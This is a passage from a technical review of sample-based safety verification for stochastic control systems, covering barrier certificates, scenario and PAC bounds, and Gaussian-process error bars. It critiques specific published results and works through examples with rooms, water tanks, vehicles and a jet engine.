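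The paper's lane-keeping example also has a bound far below the true probability. The guarantee, computed from 18 billion transitions, is that with 90% confidence a car has at least a 0.80 probability of staying out of two strips at the sides of the road for 0.3 seconds. The car drives at 5 metres per second, so it covers about 1.5 metres in that time, and the strips are at least 5.5 metres away.

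### The risk in the averages

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that an average of N̂ independent draws differs from its expected value by more than δ. The bound is (variance)/(N̂δ²), which for the rooms is 0.005/(400 × 0.05²) = 0.005. The inequality applies to a single average at one state, and the function being averaged must be chosen before the draws.

Salamati and colleagues apply Chebyshev's inequality once and conclude that the inequalities hold at all sampled states with probability 0.995. But there are six million averages, each with its own chance of being wrong, and Chebyshev's bound is loose enough that 30,000 of them could be off by more than δ. The optimiser also fits B to the same draws, so it may favour functions whose averages happen to be low. The same theorem appears in the conference version, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), *Data-Driven Safety Verification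 of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*.

If we added up the risks over all the states, we would need 2.4 billion runs per state instead of 400 to keep the total at 0.005, even for a function fixed in advance.

In this example the error is probably harmless. The noise is Gaussian and small, so the value of B after one step has a standard deviation of at most about 0.045, and averaging 400 such values reduces this to about 0.002. An error of 0.05 would be more than 20 standard deviations. But an engineer who does not know the noise distribution cannot use this argument.

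We can repair the step without extra data by treating each state and its 400 noise draws as one sample in the proof. The program that Salamati and colleagues solve is then an ordinary scenario program with six million independent samples, and the scenario bound already accounts for the fitting of B. By this bound, if we draw a new state and 400 new noise values, the averaged inequality fails with probability at most ε.

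B is now fixed and the new draws were not used to choose it, so Chebyshev's inequality applies. At any state where the true inequality fails, the inequality with the average plus δ also fails with probability at least 0.995. The share of such states is therefore at most ε/0.995, which raises ε from 4.36 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.38 × 10⁻⁶. The covering argument then continues as before, and β_s no longer enters the confidence. This version needs separate noise draws for each state, as the algorithm for the rooms specifies, and a variance bound that holds for the fitted B.

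### Replacing the average when the dynamics are known

Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design*, avoid averages. They assume that the engineer knows the system's noise-free dynamics and can sample the noise, but does not know its distribution. The noise-free dynamics must be piecewise affine, meaning that the state space splits into regions and the rule in each region is a linear map plus a constant. The noise is added to the result.

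Their certificate B also has an upper limit M. Instead of limiting the average rise, they require

B(f(x) + wᵢ) + ν ≤ B(x) + c

for every sampled noise value wᵢ and every safe state x, with ν at least εM/(1 − ε). The scenario bound then says that a new noise value breaks this inequality with probability at most ε. When the inequality holds, B ends at least ν below B(x) + c. When it fails, B can be no higher than M. The choice of ν ensures that the frequent small gains outweigh the rare large loss, so the expected value of B is at most B(x) + c.

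Each noise sample now covers all states. Because f and B are piecewise affine, the inequality over a region reduces to finitely many linear inequalities, and the search for B becomes a linear program. This approach requires no Lipschitz constant or sampled states, and the scenario bound accounts for the fitting of B.

The number of samples also depends much less on the desired confidence, growing with ln(1/β) rather than in proportion to 1/β_s as it does with Chebyshev's inequality. Mathiesen and colleagues give the example of β = 10⁻⁹, for which 1/β is a billion and ln(1/β) is about 20.7. With this β, 20 variables and ε = 0.001, the simple scenario formula from the first section gives about 81,000 noise samples. If M = 1 and the unsafe level is also 1, the allowance ν is about 0.001 per step, which lowers the guaranteed safety probability by about 0.01 over ten steps.

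The drawback is that the inequality has to hold for every sampled noise value, even the most extreme one. Among 81,000 Gaussian draws, the largest is typically more than four standard deviations from the mean. If noise in that direction raises B, then c has to cover the rise at every step, although draws in the opposite direction would cancel it in an average. Mathiesen and colleagues still report tighter bounds than comparable methods, with confidence several orders of magnitude higher, on their benchmarks, including a vehicle in wind. Their method does not apply to the original problem, in which f is also unknown.

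### What more samples change

In another example, Salamati and colleagues search for a heater controller and a certificate together. A single room starts between 22 and 23 °C and must stay between 17.5 and 27 °C for 60 steps, or five hours. They sample the temperature and the heater setting u, which ranges from 0 to 1. The table shows the outcome for different numbers of samples at two target safety probabilities. A certificate passes if μ plus the required margin is at most zero.

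| Samples N | Margin needed, L·G⁻¹(ε) | μ for 0.80 | Total for 0.80 | μ for 0.90 | Total for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 | −0.48 | 9.02 | −0.45 | 9.05 |
| 10,000 | 3 | −0.42 | 2.58 | 0.09 | 3.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.952 | −0.43 | 0.522 | 1.37 | 2.32 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.246 | −0.41 | −0.164 | 2.08 | 2.33 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.174 | −0.35 | −0.176 | 2.09 | 2.26 |

Adding samples narrows the gaps between them, so the required margin shrinks, here roughly as 1/√N. But each new sample also adds an inequality that B has to satisfy, so μ tends to rise. For a target of 0.80, the margin shrinks faster than μ rises, and the certificate passes with 1.5 million samples or more. Increasing N from 1.5 million to 3 million improves the total by only 0.012.

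More samples will not help reach a safety probability of 0.90, although Salamati and colleagues conclude that a higher safety probability requires more samples. A positive μ means that even the best B violates an inequality at the sampled points, and adding samples to a data set can never lower μ. The engineer would have to change the problem, for example by allowing a polynomial of higher degree or by choosing a smaller δ and running the system more often from each state.

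The table illustrates this trade-off well, but the certificate behind it is invalid. To keep the problem convex, Salamati and colleagues add the term u − P(x) to the expected value of B instead of inserting the controller P(x) into the dynamics. They require the inequality to hold at every state and heater setting. When u = P(x), the added term is zero and the inequality becomes the condition for the controlled room.

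This requirement is much stricter than it looks because heater settings lie between 0 and 1, so the extra term can relax the inequality by at most 1, which is small compared with the certificate's values of c = 16 and λ = 4,817. A valid certificate would therefore imply that almost any use of the heater is safe, including leaving it off. But with the heater off, the room falls below 17.5 °C in just over two hours.

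The published coefficients confirm the problem. At 20 °C with the heater off, the room cools to 19.8 °C and B rises from about 447 to 611, but the condition allows a rise of at most 17. The Lipschitz constant of 12 is also far too low, because the left side of the inequality on the dynamics changes by more than 1,000 per degree near the cold end of the range.

Salamati and colleagues also simulated 10,000 trajectories with their controller, and all of them stayed safe. If the initial states were independent random draws, this alone limits the probability of an unsafe run to at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. The simulations are much better evidence that the controller is safe than the certificate is.

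### Attempts to use fewer samples

Salamati and Zamani (2022), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, use a "wait-and-judge" bound instead of the scenario bound based on the number of variables. They first solve the program, then count the support constraints, which are the samples whose removal would change the solution. Fewer support constraints give a smaller ε, just as a smaller compression set does for a neural certificate.

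Salamati and Zamani's example is a pair of connected water tanks with levels between 1 and 10 metres. Both levels start near 2 metres and must stay out of an unsafe region above 9 metres for five steps of 0.1 seconds each. For a safety probability of 0.90 with 99% confidence, they report that the number of sampled states falls from 1,337,297 to 70,000 and the computing time from two hours to less than 30 seconds.

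Most of this saving comes from the choice of margin. The larger number comes from the formula in the 2021 conference version, with a required margin of 0.04. The program returned μ = −0.1025, so a margin of 0.10 would have been enough, and the same formula gives only about 214,000 states for that margin.

The smaller number comes from values of ε that do not solve the paper's own equation. With seven support constraints among 500 samples, Salamati and Zamani report ε = 0.0087, which is below 7/500 = 0.014. The equation gives about 0.04. For the final run with 70,000 samples, they use an upper limit of ten support constraints and report ε = 0.000067, whereas the equation gives about 0.00036. The ordinary scenario bound for this program's nine variables gives 0.00025, so the new bound is worse with ten support constraints. It can help when there are fewer; with two, the number of samples would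 fall by about a third.

Salamati's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Data-driven Techniques for Verification and Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), adds a repetitive version of the method. It fits a certificate to 70,000 states, tests it on 1,017,100 fresh ones, and starts again with new data if too many of them violate the inequalities. The predicted average was 636 rounds, but the tank example needed five and took 22 seconds. This version saves computing time because each optimisation is small, but the five rounds used 5.4 million states, about four times as many as the original method.

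A combined version counts the support constraints and also tests on fresh states. Salamati reports that it succeeded in one round, which took five seconds and used 294,780 test states. However, the count of two support constraints comes from a run with 100 samples, while the certificate was fitted to 70,000.

All the calculations for the tanks, including the one with 1,337,297 states, also use the wrong radius. The theorem in the thesis requires G⁻¹(ε), which is about 10.2√ε for a square with sides of 9 metres, but the worked examples use √ε. With the correct radius, the original calculation gives −0.10 + 0.41 = +0.31 instead of a negative number, and the other versions fail by more. With the stated Lipschitz constant of 11.03 and the same μ, the original method would need about 21 million states, each with 400 runs.

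## From one safe step to a safe trajectory

Without a Lipschitz constant, a test on sampled states can miss a small violation set whose position is unknown. Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1 and advances by 0.0005 per step until it stops at 1. The only exception is a strip from 0.9 to 0.901, from which the system jumps to an unsafe state outside the interval. Let the barrier certificate B be 0 on the interval and 1 at the unsafe state. B increases only on steps from the strip, so the strip is the violation set.

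A state drawn uniformly from the interval falls in the strip with probability 0.1%. But the strip is twice as wide as a step, so no trajectory can jump over it. Every trajectory that starts below the strip, as 90% of the interval does, therefore ends in the unsafe set. A tester who runs the system for one step from each of 1,000 random states has a 37% chance of missing the strip and seeing no violation.

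### When a small violation set does protect trajectories

A tester who samples only individual states needs to know how the states visited during a run compare with those in the sample. Rickard and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling whole trajectories.

Let D be the violation set, and suppose that a sampled state falls in D with probability at most ε. Suppose also that at every step of a run, the probability density of the state is at most κ times the sampling density. The state x(k) then lies in D with probability at most κε. A run can become unsafe within T steps only if at least one of the states x(0), …, x(T − 1) lies in D. Adding up the T probabilities gives

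P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ Tκε.

The density limit only has to hold inside D. In the strip example, if runs start uniformly on the interval, κ = 1 and the bound for 100 steps is 10%. The true figure is 5.05%, because only runs that start between 0.8505 and 0.901 reach the strip in time. If every run starts at 0, all the probability is concentrated at one moving point and no finite κ exists. Those runs stay safe for 1,800 steps and then all fail at the same step.

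Sampling states instead of runs multiplies the number of steps needed by roughly κ. Suppose a tester wants to show, with 99% confidence and a certificate fixed in advance, that at most 1% of runs become unsafe within 100 steps. Sampling runs takes 459 runs without a violation, or 45,900 steps. Sampling states with κ = 1 requires ε = 0.0001 and 46,050 steps, which is nearly the same number. With κ = 10, it requires ten times as many steps.

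Stable systems tend to have a large κ because they bring states closer together. If every step halves the distance to the equilibrium, runs that start spread across an interval occupy 1/1,024 of its length after ten steps, so κ is 1,024. With two state variables, κ is over a million.

Random noise limits κ, since the density after a step with added noise cannot exceed the peak density of the noise. But this limit can be very high. In the three-room example of the previous section, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 °C, it is about 1.4 × 10⁸. Multiplying that by the ε of 4.36 × 10⁻⁶ gives a number far above 1, so the six million sampled states would give no guarantee about trajectories by this route.

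### A one-step guarantee for unknown systems

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considers systems x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k)) where f and the distribution of the noise w are unknown. The method uses no Lipschitz constants, but its guarantee covers only a single step from most states. With confidence 1 − β, for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set X, the next state is also in X with probability at least 1 − α₂.

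Their certificate h has the opposite sign to B, so it is non-negative on X and negative outside. The condition on the dynamics is

h(f(x, w)) ≥ γh(x),

with γ between 0 and 1. They draw N states uniformly from X, run one step from each, and solve a linear program for the m weights of h and a slack ξ ≥ 0. The slack is the largest amount by which a sampled step breaks the condition. They accept the certificate if ξ = 0.

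Each sample consists of a random state and a random noise value, so the scenario bound limits the probability that a new pair breaks the condition. This joint probability is the average, over all states x, of p(x), the probability that a step from x breaks the condition. If more than a fraction α₁ of the states had p(x) ≥ α₂, the average would be above α₁α₂. This is Markov's inequality, and it means that a joint bound of α₁α₂ is enough for the guarantee. The scenario formula then becomes

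N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂)) (ln(1/β) + m + 1).

For α₁ = α₂ = 0.05, β = 0.01 and m = 10, this is 800 × (4.61 + 11), or 12,485 samples.

For certificates that are not linear in their weights, including some neural networks, Wu and colleagues use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. With VC dimension v, the requirement is

N ≥ (5/(α₁α₂)) (ln(4/β) + v ln(40/(α₁α₂))).

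Taking v = m + 1 = 11 for the same linear certificate gives 224,951 samples, 18 times as many.

Wu and colleagues prefer the split guarantee to the joint one because it separates uncertainty about the state from uncertainty about the noise. The split guarantee is easier to interpret but weaker. The joint bound limits the average failure probability to 0.0025, while the split guarantee alone would allow an average of 0.0975, since 5% of the states could fail every time and the rest could fail 5% of the time.

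### The certificate adds nothing to the test

Wu and colleagues construct h in a way that makes the linear program unnecessary. They fix h at −1 outside X and use a polynomial with non-negative weights inside, so h has the right sign everywhere. If all the weights are zero, h is 0 throughout X, and the condition holds with ξ = 0 at every sample whose next state is in X. If a sampled step leaves X, its next state has h = −1, and no choice of weights can bring ξ down to zero. The program therefore accepts exactly when no sampled step leaves X.

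An engineer can check this without any certificate. The property "the next state is in X" is fixed before the data are drawn, so the (1 − ε)^N calculation applies. With ε = 0.0025 and 99% confidence, this direct test requires 1,840 samples, compared with 12,485 for the scenario formula. In the paper's first example, a two-variable system on a disc of radius 0.8 with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, the direct test requires 5,520 samples, compared with 15,053.

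A second method draws several noise values at each sampled state and accepts under the same condition. This helps when states are expensive to sample but noise is cheap. For 1,000 states and ten noise values at each, Wu and colleagues report that at least 80% of the states have a next-step safety probability of 0.96 or more. Their theorem gives only about 0.90 for these numbers because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is loose here. But the reported figure is still correct, as a direct calculation shows:

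1. By the scenario bound, a new state with ten new noise values produces at least one failure with probability at most 0.0376.
2. By Markov's inequality, at most 20% of the states have a chance of 0.188 or more of producing a failure in ten draws.
3. At any other state, (1 − p)¹⁰ is more than 0.812, so p is below 0.021 and the next step is safe with probability at least 0.979.

A third method uses a stochastic barrier certificate, which can be informative even when some noise values lead out of X. For a model of two interacting species, it gives a lower bound of 0.30 on the next-step safety probability at the state (−0.8, −0.5), where the true probability is 0.45. But in the five examples where the first two methods also succeed, the certificate is again zero on average, and the bound of 0.99 comes entirely from the allowance for sampling error.

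### A correction to an earlier nested guarantee

The one-step paper also corrects a theorem from *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). That theorem concerns states and times instead of states and noise values. Its proof applies the scenario bound first to the states and then to the times, using the same sampled times in both rounds. By the second round, the certificate depends on those times, so they are no longer independent test samples and the guarantee does not follow.

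Wu and colleagues use the scenario bound only once and then imagine a fresh set of noise values at a given state. These values appear only in the proof, so nobody has to collect them. The proof first shows that, with some positive probability over the fresh values, the state's true failure probability is below α₂. But the true failure probability does not depend on the fresh values, so if it is below α₂ for some of them, it is below α₂ for all of them. The probability over the fresh values can therefore be set at almost any positive level, and Wu and colleagues choose 0.001 to keep the number of noise values per state low.

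### Applying the guarantee again at every step

According to the paper's abstract, the one-step guarantee "can be applied recursively at each time step" to give assurances over longer horizons. The strip example shows how this can fail. The guarantee holds there with α₁ = 0.001 and any α₂, because 99.9% of states have a perfectly safe next step. But after one step the state is no longer a uniform draw from X, and the dynamics carry nearly every run to the remaining 0.1%.

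The argument still fails if an operator observes the current state, because the guarantee does not identify which states belong to the exceptional fraction. The third method gives a number for each state, and Wu and colleagues list these numbers along a simulated run of the species model: 0.30, 0.54, 0.71 and so on. They are useful for monitoring, but each is reliable only if the visited state is not an exception, and their product along one observed run is not the safety probability of a new run.

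If κ is known, the joint bound extends to trajectories. The probability of leaving X within T steps is at most Tκα₁α₂. For α₁ = α₂ = 0.05 and T = 100, this bound is 25% even in the favourable case κ = 1.

One of the paper's checks gives more information about trajectories than the certificate does. Wu and colleagues use the driving simulator CARLA to certify that a car with a standard speed controller stays between 20 and 60 km/h for one more step, with α₁ = α₂ = 0.05. They then simulate the car from 1,000 random initial speeds, and every run stays in the range throughout. These runs alone show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of leaving the range during a run of that length is at most 0.46%.

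### Almost-invariant sets

An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, look for approximately invariant sets when f is unknown and there is no noise. They call a set ε-almost-invariant if the states from which the system leaves it in one step make up at most a fraction ε of X. By this definition, the whole interval in the strip example is 0.001-almost-invariant.

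Wang and Jungers draw N initial states uniformly from X and record a long trajectory from each. Let O_k be the set of states whose trajectories stay in X for at least k steps. These sets shrink as k grows, and their limit O_∞ contains the states that never leave X. The method has to pick k from the data, and they analyse two ways of doing so.

The simpler rule picks the first k for which no sampled trajectory leaves X at step k + 1. The probability that O_k then fails to be ε-almost-invariant is at most

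(1/ε)(1 − ε)^N.

The factor 1/ε is there because the rule could stop at any of several bad values of k. The shares of X that leave at different steps add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/ε steps can have a share of ε or more. For ε = 0.01 and 99% confidence, the rule needs 917 trajectories.

The better rule sets k to the latest exit time in the data. This removes the factor 1/ε and reduces the number of trajectories required to 459. It also gives a stronger conclusion, because ε now bounds the share of states that are in O_k but leave X at any later time.

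The two rules return very different sets in the strip example with 1,000 trajectories. In 37% of data sets, no trajectory leaves at the first step, and the simpler rule returns the entire interval. In most other cases, it stops within a few steps and returns nearly the entire interval. Its guarantee is correct, but about 90% of the states in the returned set eventually become unsafe. The better rule continues until the last exit, after about 1,800 steps. It returns the part of the interval above the strip, plus the few states below the lowest sampled starting point, which on average make up about 0.1% of X.

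The better rule requires knowing that the remaining trajectories never leave X, and no finite recording can show this. Wang and Jungers treat a trajectory as staying in X if it has not left over a long horizon and its newest state is close to one of its earlier states. This is sensible for the stable systems they have in mind, whose trajectories settle down, but it can wrongly accept a trajectory that drifts slowly. In the strip example, each state is within 0.0005 of the one before, so with a tolerance of 0.001 and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the criterion accepts trajectories that start below 0.4, all of which fail later.

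The result also describes a set only implicitly, because checking whether a state belongs to O_k requires running the system for k steps. Wang and Jungers therefore add a second stage, which uses a larger number of shorter trajectories to find explicit inner and outer approximations.

### Known dynamics and unknown noise

In a later paper, the group behind the one-step guarantee acknowledges that a separate guarantee for each state "does not directly extend to k-step safety". Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, obtain a guarantee for whole trajectories by assuming that f is known and only the noise distribution is unknown. They also question Salamati and colleagues' use of Chebyshev's inequality, for one of the reasons given in the previous section.

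Knowing f makes it possible to test one noise value at every state. For each of M sampled noise values wⱼ, the program requires

h(f(x, wⱼ)) ≥ γh(x) at every x in X,

together with h ≤ 0 outside X. The certified set X_s contains the states in X where h is positive. Mathiesen and colleagues impose their noise samples in a similar way, but only for piecewise affine systems, whereas this method allows general continuous dynamics. If h is linear in its m weights and

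M ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + m),

then with confidence 1 − β, a new noise value breaks the inequality anywhere in X with probability at most ε.

We call a noise value good if the inequality holds for it at every state. A good value maps every state in X_s to a state in X_s. A run of k steps draws k independent noise values, and all of them are good with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. The k-step safety probability from any state in X_s is therefore at least (1 − ε)^k. The density factor κ does not appear in this bound, because a good value has no exceptional states that the run could reach.

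The first example is an oscillator on a disc of radius 1, with noise between −0.6 and 0.6 that rarely exceeds 0.2 in size. For ε = 0.01, a certificate of degree four has 15 weights, and the formula requires 4,382 noise samples for 99.9% confidence. The five-step safety probability is then at least 0.951 on a set that fills 65% of the disc. A worst-case method that covers every noise value in the range certifies 45% of the disc, though for all time. Raising ε to 0.5 enlarges the first set to 86% of the disc, but the five-step bound falls to 0.03.

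For the species model with noise concentrated near zero, the worst-case method finds no certificate. The sampled version with ε = 0.05 guarantees three safe steps with probability 0.857. For a jet engine model with noise spread evenly over a wide range, even the sampled version returns an empty set for every ε up to 0.99. Wu and colleagues then turn to a stochastic barrier certificate, for which they prove only a one-step guarantee.

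That one-step guarantee, like Wu and colleagues' VC bound for more general certificates, applies to each state separately. For any given state, the data lead to a wrong bound with probability at most β, but different data sets may give wrong bounds at different states. Wu and colleagues leave the extension to several steps for future work. A simple argument extends the VC bound to several steps, as long as the system itself does not depend on the data.

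A new run is then independent of the noise samples. Each state it visits has a wrong bound with probability at most β, so over 100 steps the run visits such a state with probability at most 100β. For β = 10⁻⁹, which requires few extra samples, this is 10⁻⁷, averaged over possible data sets. By Markov's inequality, for all but at most one data set in ten thousand, a new run visits a state with a wrong bound with probability at most 0.001. For these data sets, if the one-step failure probability is at most ε wherever the bound is correct, a run that starts in X_s leaves it within 100 steps with probability at most 100ε + 0.001.

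The argument does not work for sampled states. A state in the strip gets a wrong bound whenever the sample misses the strip, which happens in 37% of data sets of size 1,000.

### Staying safe forever

The bound (1 − ε)^k shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. With ε = 0.03, it is below 0.05 after 100 steps. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) removes the dependence on the horizon using a robust invariant set, which the system cannot leave under any possible noise value. The result requires that f is known and continuous, that X is closed and bounded, and that the range of the noise is a known closed and bounded set. Every region of that range, however small, must have positive probability.

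Under these assumptions, they prove that X contains a robust invariant set if and only if at least one state has a positive probability of staying in X forever. The "only if" direction is immediate, since a run that starts in such a set never leaves it. The proof of the "if" direction goes as follows.

1. Let V(x) be the probability of staying in X forever from x. V attains a maximum on X, and by assumption the maximum is positive.
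2. V(x) equals the average of V over the possible next states, where states outside X count as zero. If V is at its maximum at x, an average of values no larger than the maximum must equal the maximum, so V is also at its maximum at the next state, with probability one.
3. The states where V is at its maximum therefore form a set S that runs leave with probability zero.
4. If some noise value led out of S, then by continuity all nearby noise values would too. They have positive probability together, which contradicts step 3. So no noise value leads out of S.

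The theorem also shows when the search cannot succeed. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so if it is added at every step, each step from a bounded safe set has at least a fixed positive chance of leaving the set. The temperatures of the three rooms in the previous section, for instance, would eventually leave any bounded range, even if a certificate had been found for three steps.

The method first computes a robust invariant set S from f and the range of the noise, without using samples. It then uses M noise samples to find a function h that is at most 0 outside X and grows by a factor γ > 1 at every step from a state outside S. Let H be the largest value of h on the part of X outside S. A run that starts with h at b or above must enter S within

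K = ⌊log_γ(H/b)⌋ + 1

steps as long as its noise values are good, because h would otherwise exceed H. With γ = 1.1, a run that starts at a quarter of H takes at most 15 steps. Once in S, the run stays there whatever the noise does. So with confidence 1 − β, the run is safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K, where K counts only the steps needed to reach S.

In the first example, each step multiplies the distance r from the origin by |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)w|, with w between −1 and 1. The largest robust invariant set is the disc r² ≤ 0.1, which covers 10% of the safe disc of radius 1. With 1,528 noise samples, ε = 0.03 and 179 seconds of computation, Wu and colleagues certify 86.9% of the safe disc. The guaranteed probability falls from 0.97 at starting points where K = 1 to 0.63 where K = 15. At the point (0.45, 0), K = 2 and the guaranteed probability is 0.9409.

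The true probability from that point is practically 1, because w has a standard deviation of only 0.07 and a typical step halves the distance to the origin. Given S, a direct test can give a much closer lower bound. The 1,528 noise values are enough to simulate 764 two-step runs from (0.45, 0), and almost certainly all of them reach S. If they do, then with the same 99.9% confidence, a run from this point stays safe forever with probability at least 0.991. Unlike h, which covers most of the disc, this test covers only one starting point.

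Wu and colleagues tested the method on nine systems. The table shows the share of the safe set that the method certified for four of them, averaged over three repetitions.

| System | State variables | Robust invariant set | Safe forever with probability at least 0.8 | At least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2 | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Two interacting species | 2 | 67% | 89% | 92% |
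| Nonlinear oscillator | 2 | 30% | 57% | 64% |
| Six-variable polynomial system | 6 | 6.5% | 19% | 73% |

S can be smaller than the largest robust invariant set. In the species model, Wu and colleagues replaced the largest set with one that fills only 11.6% of the safe set and still certified up to 89.1%. However, a smaller target can take more steps to reach, which weakens the bound.

The infinite-time paper also handles a computational detail that affects the number of samples. Both papers check an inequality at every state of X by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which proves that it is never negative. Restricting the check to X requires auxiliary polynomials called multipliers. The program printed in the finite-time paper uses one multiplier for all noise samples, and the optimiser fits its coefficients to the data as additional variables. But that paper's sample formula counts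 only the weights of h.

In the oscillator example, a multiplier of degree ten, which would match the degree of the other terms, has 66 coefficients. Counting them raises ε from 0.01 to 0.04 for the same 4,382 samples and lowers the five-step bound from 0.951 to 0.81. Wu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the multipliers in advance with a separate set of noise samples. This leaves only one scaling factor to fit, so they replace m with m + 1 in the formula.

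The infinite-time guarantee depends heavily on the assumed range of the noise. The samples bound how often a new noise value breaks the growth condition on the way to S, but they cannot rule out values outside the assumed range. If such a value occurs on average once in a million steps, 1,528 samples will almost certainly include none, but a system that runs for a million steps has a 63% chance of meeting at least one. After that, the proof no longer guarantees that the state stays inside S.

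## Barrier certificates built on Gaussian-process and kernel error bounds

Most of the methods so far use samples to test a certificate. An engineer can also use samples to learn the unknown dynamics f, with an error bound that holds at every state simultaneously. The engineer then looks for a certificate whose inequality holds for all dynamics within that bound.

### An error bar that covers every state

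A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of states follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′|²/2ℓ²), which makes values nearly equal at states much closer together than the length-scale ℓ and nearly independent at states many length-scales apart.

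Suppose f has one component and an engineer has measured yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise at N states. Let K be the matrix of all k(xᵢ, xⱼ), let k(x) be the list of all k(x, xᵢ), and let λ be the assumed noise variance. Conditioning the process on the measurements gives a mean μ and a deviation σ:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,
σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

If f really were a random draw from the process, σ(x) would be the standard deviation of the error at x. But f is a fixed function, and a certificate needs a bound for all states together. With probability at least 1 − δ over the measurement noise, it should be true that

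|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ bσ(x) at every state x.

Here δ plays the role that β played in earlier sections.

Finding b requires an assumption about f, usually that f belongs to the kernel's function space, which contains all weighted sums Σ aᵢk(·, zᵢ) and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ), and it is large for functions that take large values or vary quickly. The engineer must also know an upper bound Γ on ‖f‖.

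Without noise, the bound then takes two lines. In this space, f(x) is the inner product of f with k(·, x), and μ(x) is a weighted sum Σ wᵢf(xᵢ), so

f(x) − μ(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − Σ wᵢk(·, xᵢ)⟩.

An inner product is at most the product of the two norms, and the norm of the right-hand function is σ(x). So the error is at most Γσ(x), which gives b = Γ.

For the squared-exponential kernel, the same argument shows that f changes by at most Γ/ℓ per unit of distance, so a norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant. The norm bound also limits how sharply f can bend, which gives a tighter error bound than the Lipschitz constant alone. With ℓ = 1 and measurements at −0.1 and 0.1, the Lipschitz constant allows an error of up to 0.1Γ at 0, while the kernel bound Γσ(0) is 0.007Γ, about 14 times smaller.

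Noise adds a second term to b. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a form that a computer can evaluate from the data:

b = Γ + (s/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

where s limits the size of the noise in the way a standard deviation does.

### The tightened barrier condition

Consider a continuous-time system with velocity f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input and g is known. Each component fⱼ has its own error bar eⱼ(x) = bⱼσⱼ(x), so f = μ + d for some unknown d with |dⱼ| ≤ eⱼ. The error d can add at most Σⱼ |∂B/∂xⱼ| eⱼ to the rate of change of B. The barrier condition therefore becomes

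∇B(x)·(μ(x) + g(x)u) + Σⱼ |∂B/∂xⱼ| eⱼ(x) ≤ 0,

and at every state some permitted u must satisfy it. If all n error bars are correct, which happens with probability at least 1 − nδ, the true system satisfies the original condition and every trajectory from the initial set is safe. The engineer can check the tightened condition without running the system, because μ and σ are explicit formulas.

The one-variable example from the first section shows what the error bar costs. Suppose the learned model happens to equal f(x) = 0.5x + 0.25x², but the engineer knows it only to within 0.05. With B(x) = x², the condition becomes

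(|f(x)| + 0.05)² ≤ x² + c.

At x = 0 the left side is 0.0025, so c cannot be zero. The worst state is x = 1.9, where B could rise by 0.0095. With c = 0.01, the guarantee covers only horizons shorter than 125 steps instead of all time.

### A jet engine and 35 measurements

Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, apply this method to a jet engine model with two state variables. The engine starts with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1. It must avoid all states with x₂ ≥ 2 and all states with both x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ −2.5. The input takes one of nine values between −2 and 2 and acts only on x₂.

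They measure the velocity at 35 random states with noise of 0.01 and fit a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. The largest σ is 0.036, and they fix the error bar at ±0.05 for both components. They then use an SMT solver to find a quadratic B, adding counterexamples until none remain.

Jagtap and colleagues conclude that the engine stays safe with probability at least 0.9839. This figure is a confidence level, not a safety probability, because the engine has no random noise.

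The theorem's formula for b contains the norm of f and the information gain, a measure of how much N measurements can reveal about f. Jagtap and colleagues call both hard to compute, so they estimate the figure by simulation instead. They count how often the learned model stays within 0.05 of the true f in a million realisations, which is possible only if f is known.

The theorem would not have given a useful number anyway. Its formula is an older one with large constants:

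b = √( 2‖f‖² + 300 × (information gain) × ln³((N + 1)/δ) ).

With this kernel and noise, a single measurement already has an information gain of about 6. Even without the norm, this gain makes b greater than 1,000 and the error bar about ±37, although no component of the velocity exceeds 31 anywhere in the state space.

The norm is infinite. Continuity does not guarantee a finite norm, although Jagtap and colleagues argue that f satisfies the norm assumption because it is continuous. Every function in the squared-exponential kernel's space is analytic and tends to zero far from the origin. Such a function cannot match a non-zero polynomial on any region, because it would then match it everywhere, and a non-zero polynomial does not tend to zero. The jet engine's equations are polynomials, so f is not in the space. Fiedler and colleagues note more generally that functions in such a space can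 approximate any continuous function, but that membership is a much stricter condition.

The printed certificate also violates the conditions it must satisfy. At the initial state (1, −1), B should be at most 0 but is about 34, and at the unsafe state (−1, −2.5), it should be positive but is about −315. These failures affect only small corners, so a misprint could explain them. But at (0, −0.32), B increases for every input, and correcting a few digits would not fix this kind of failure.

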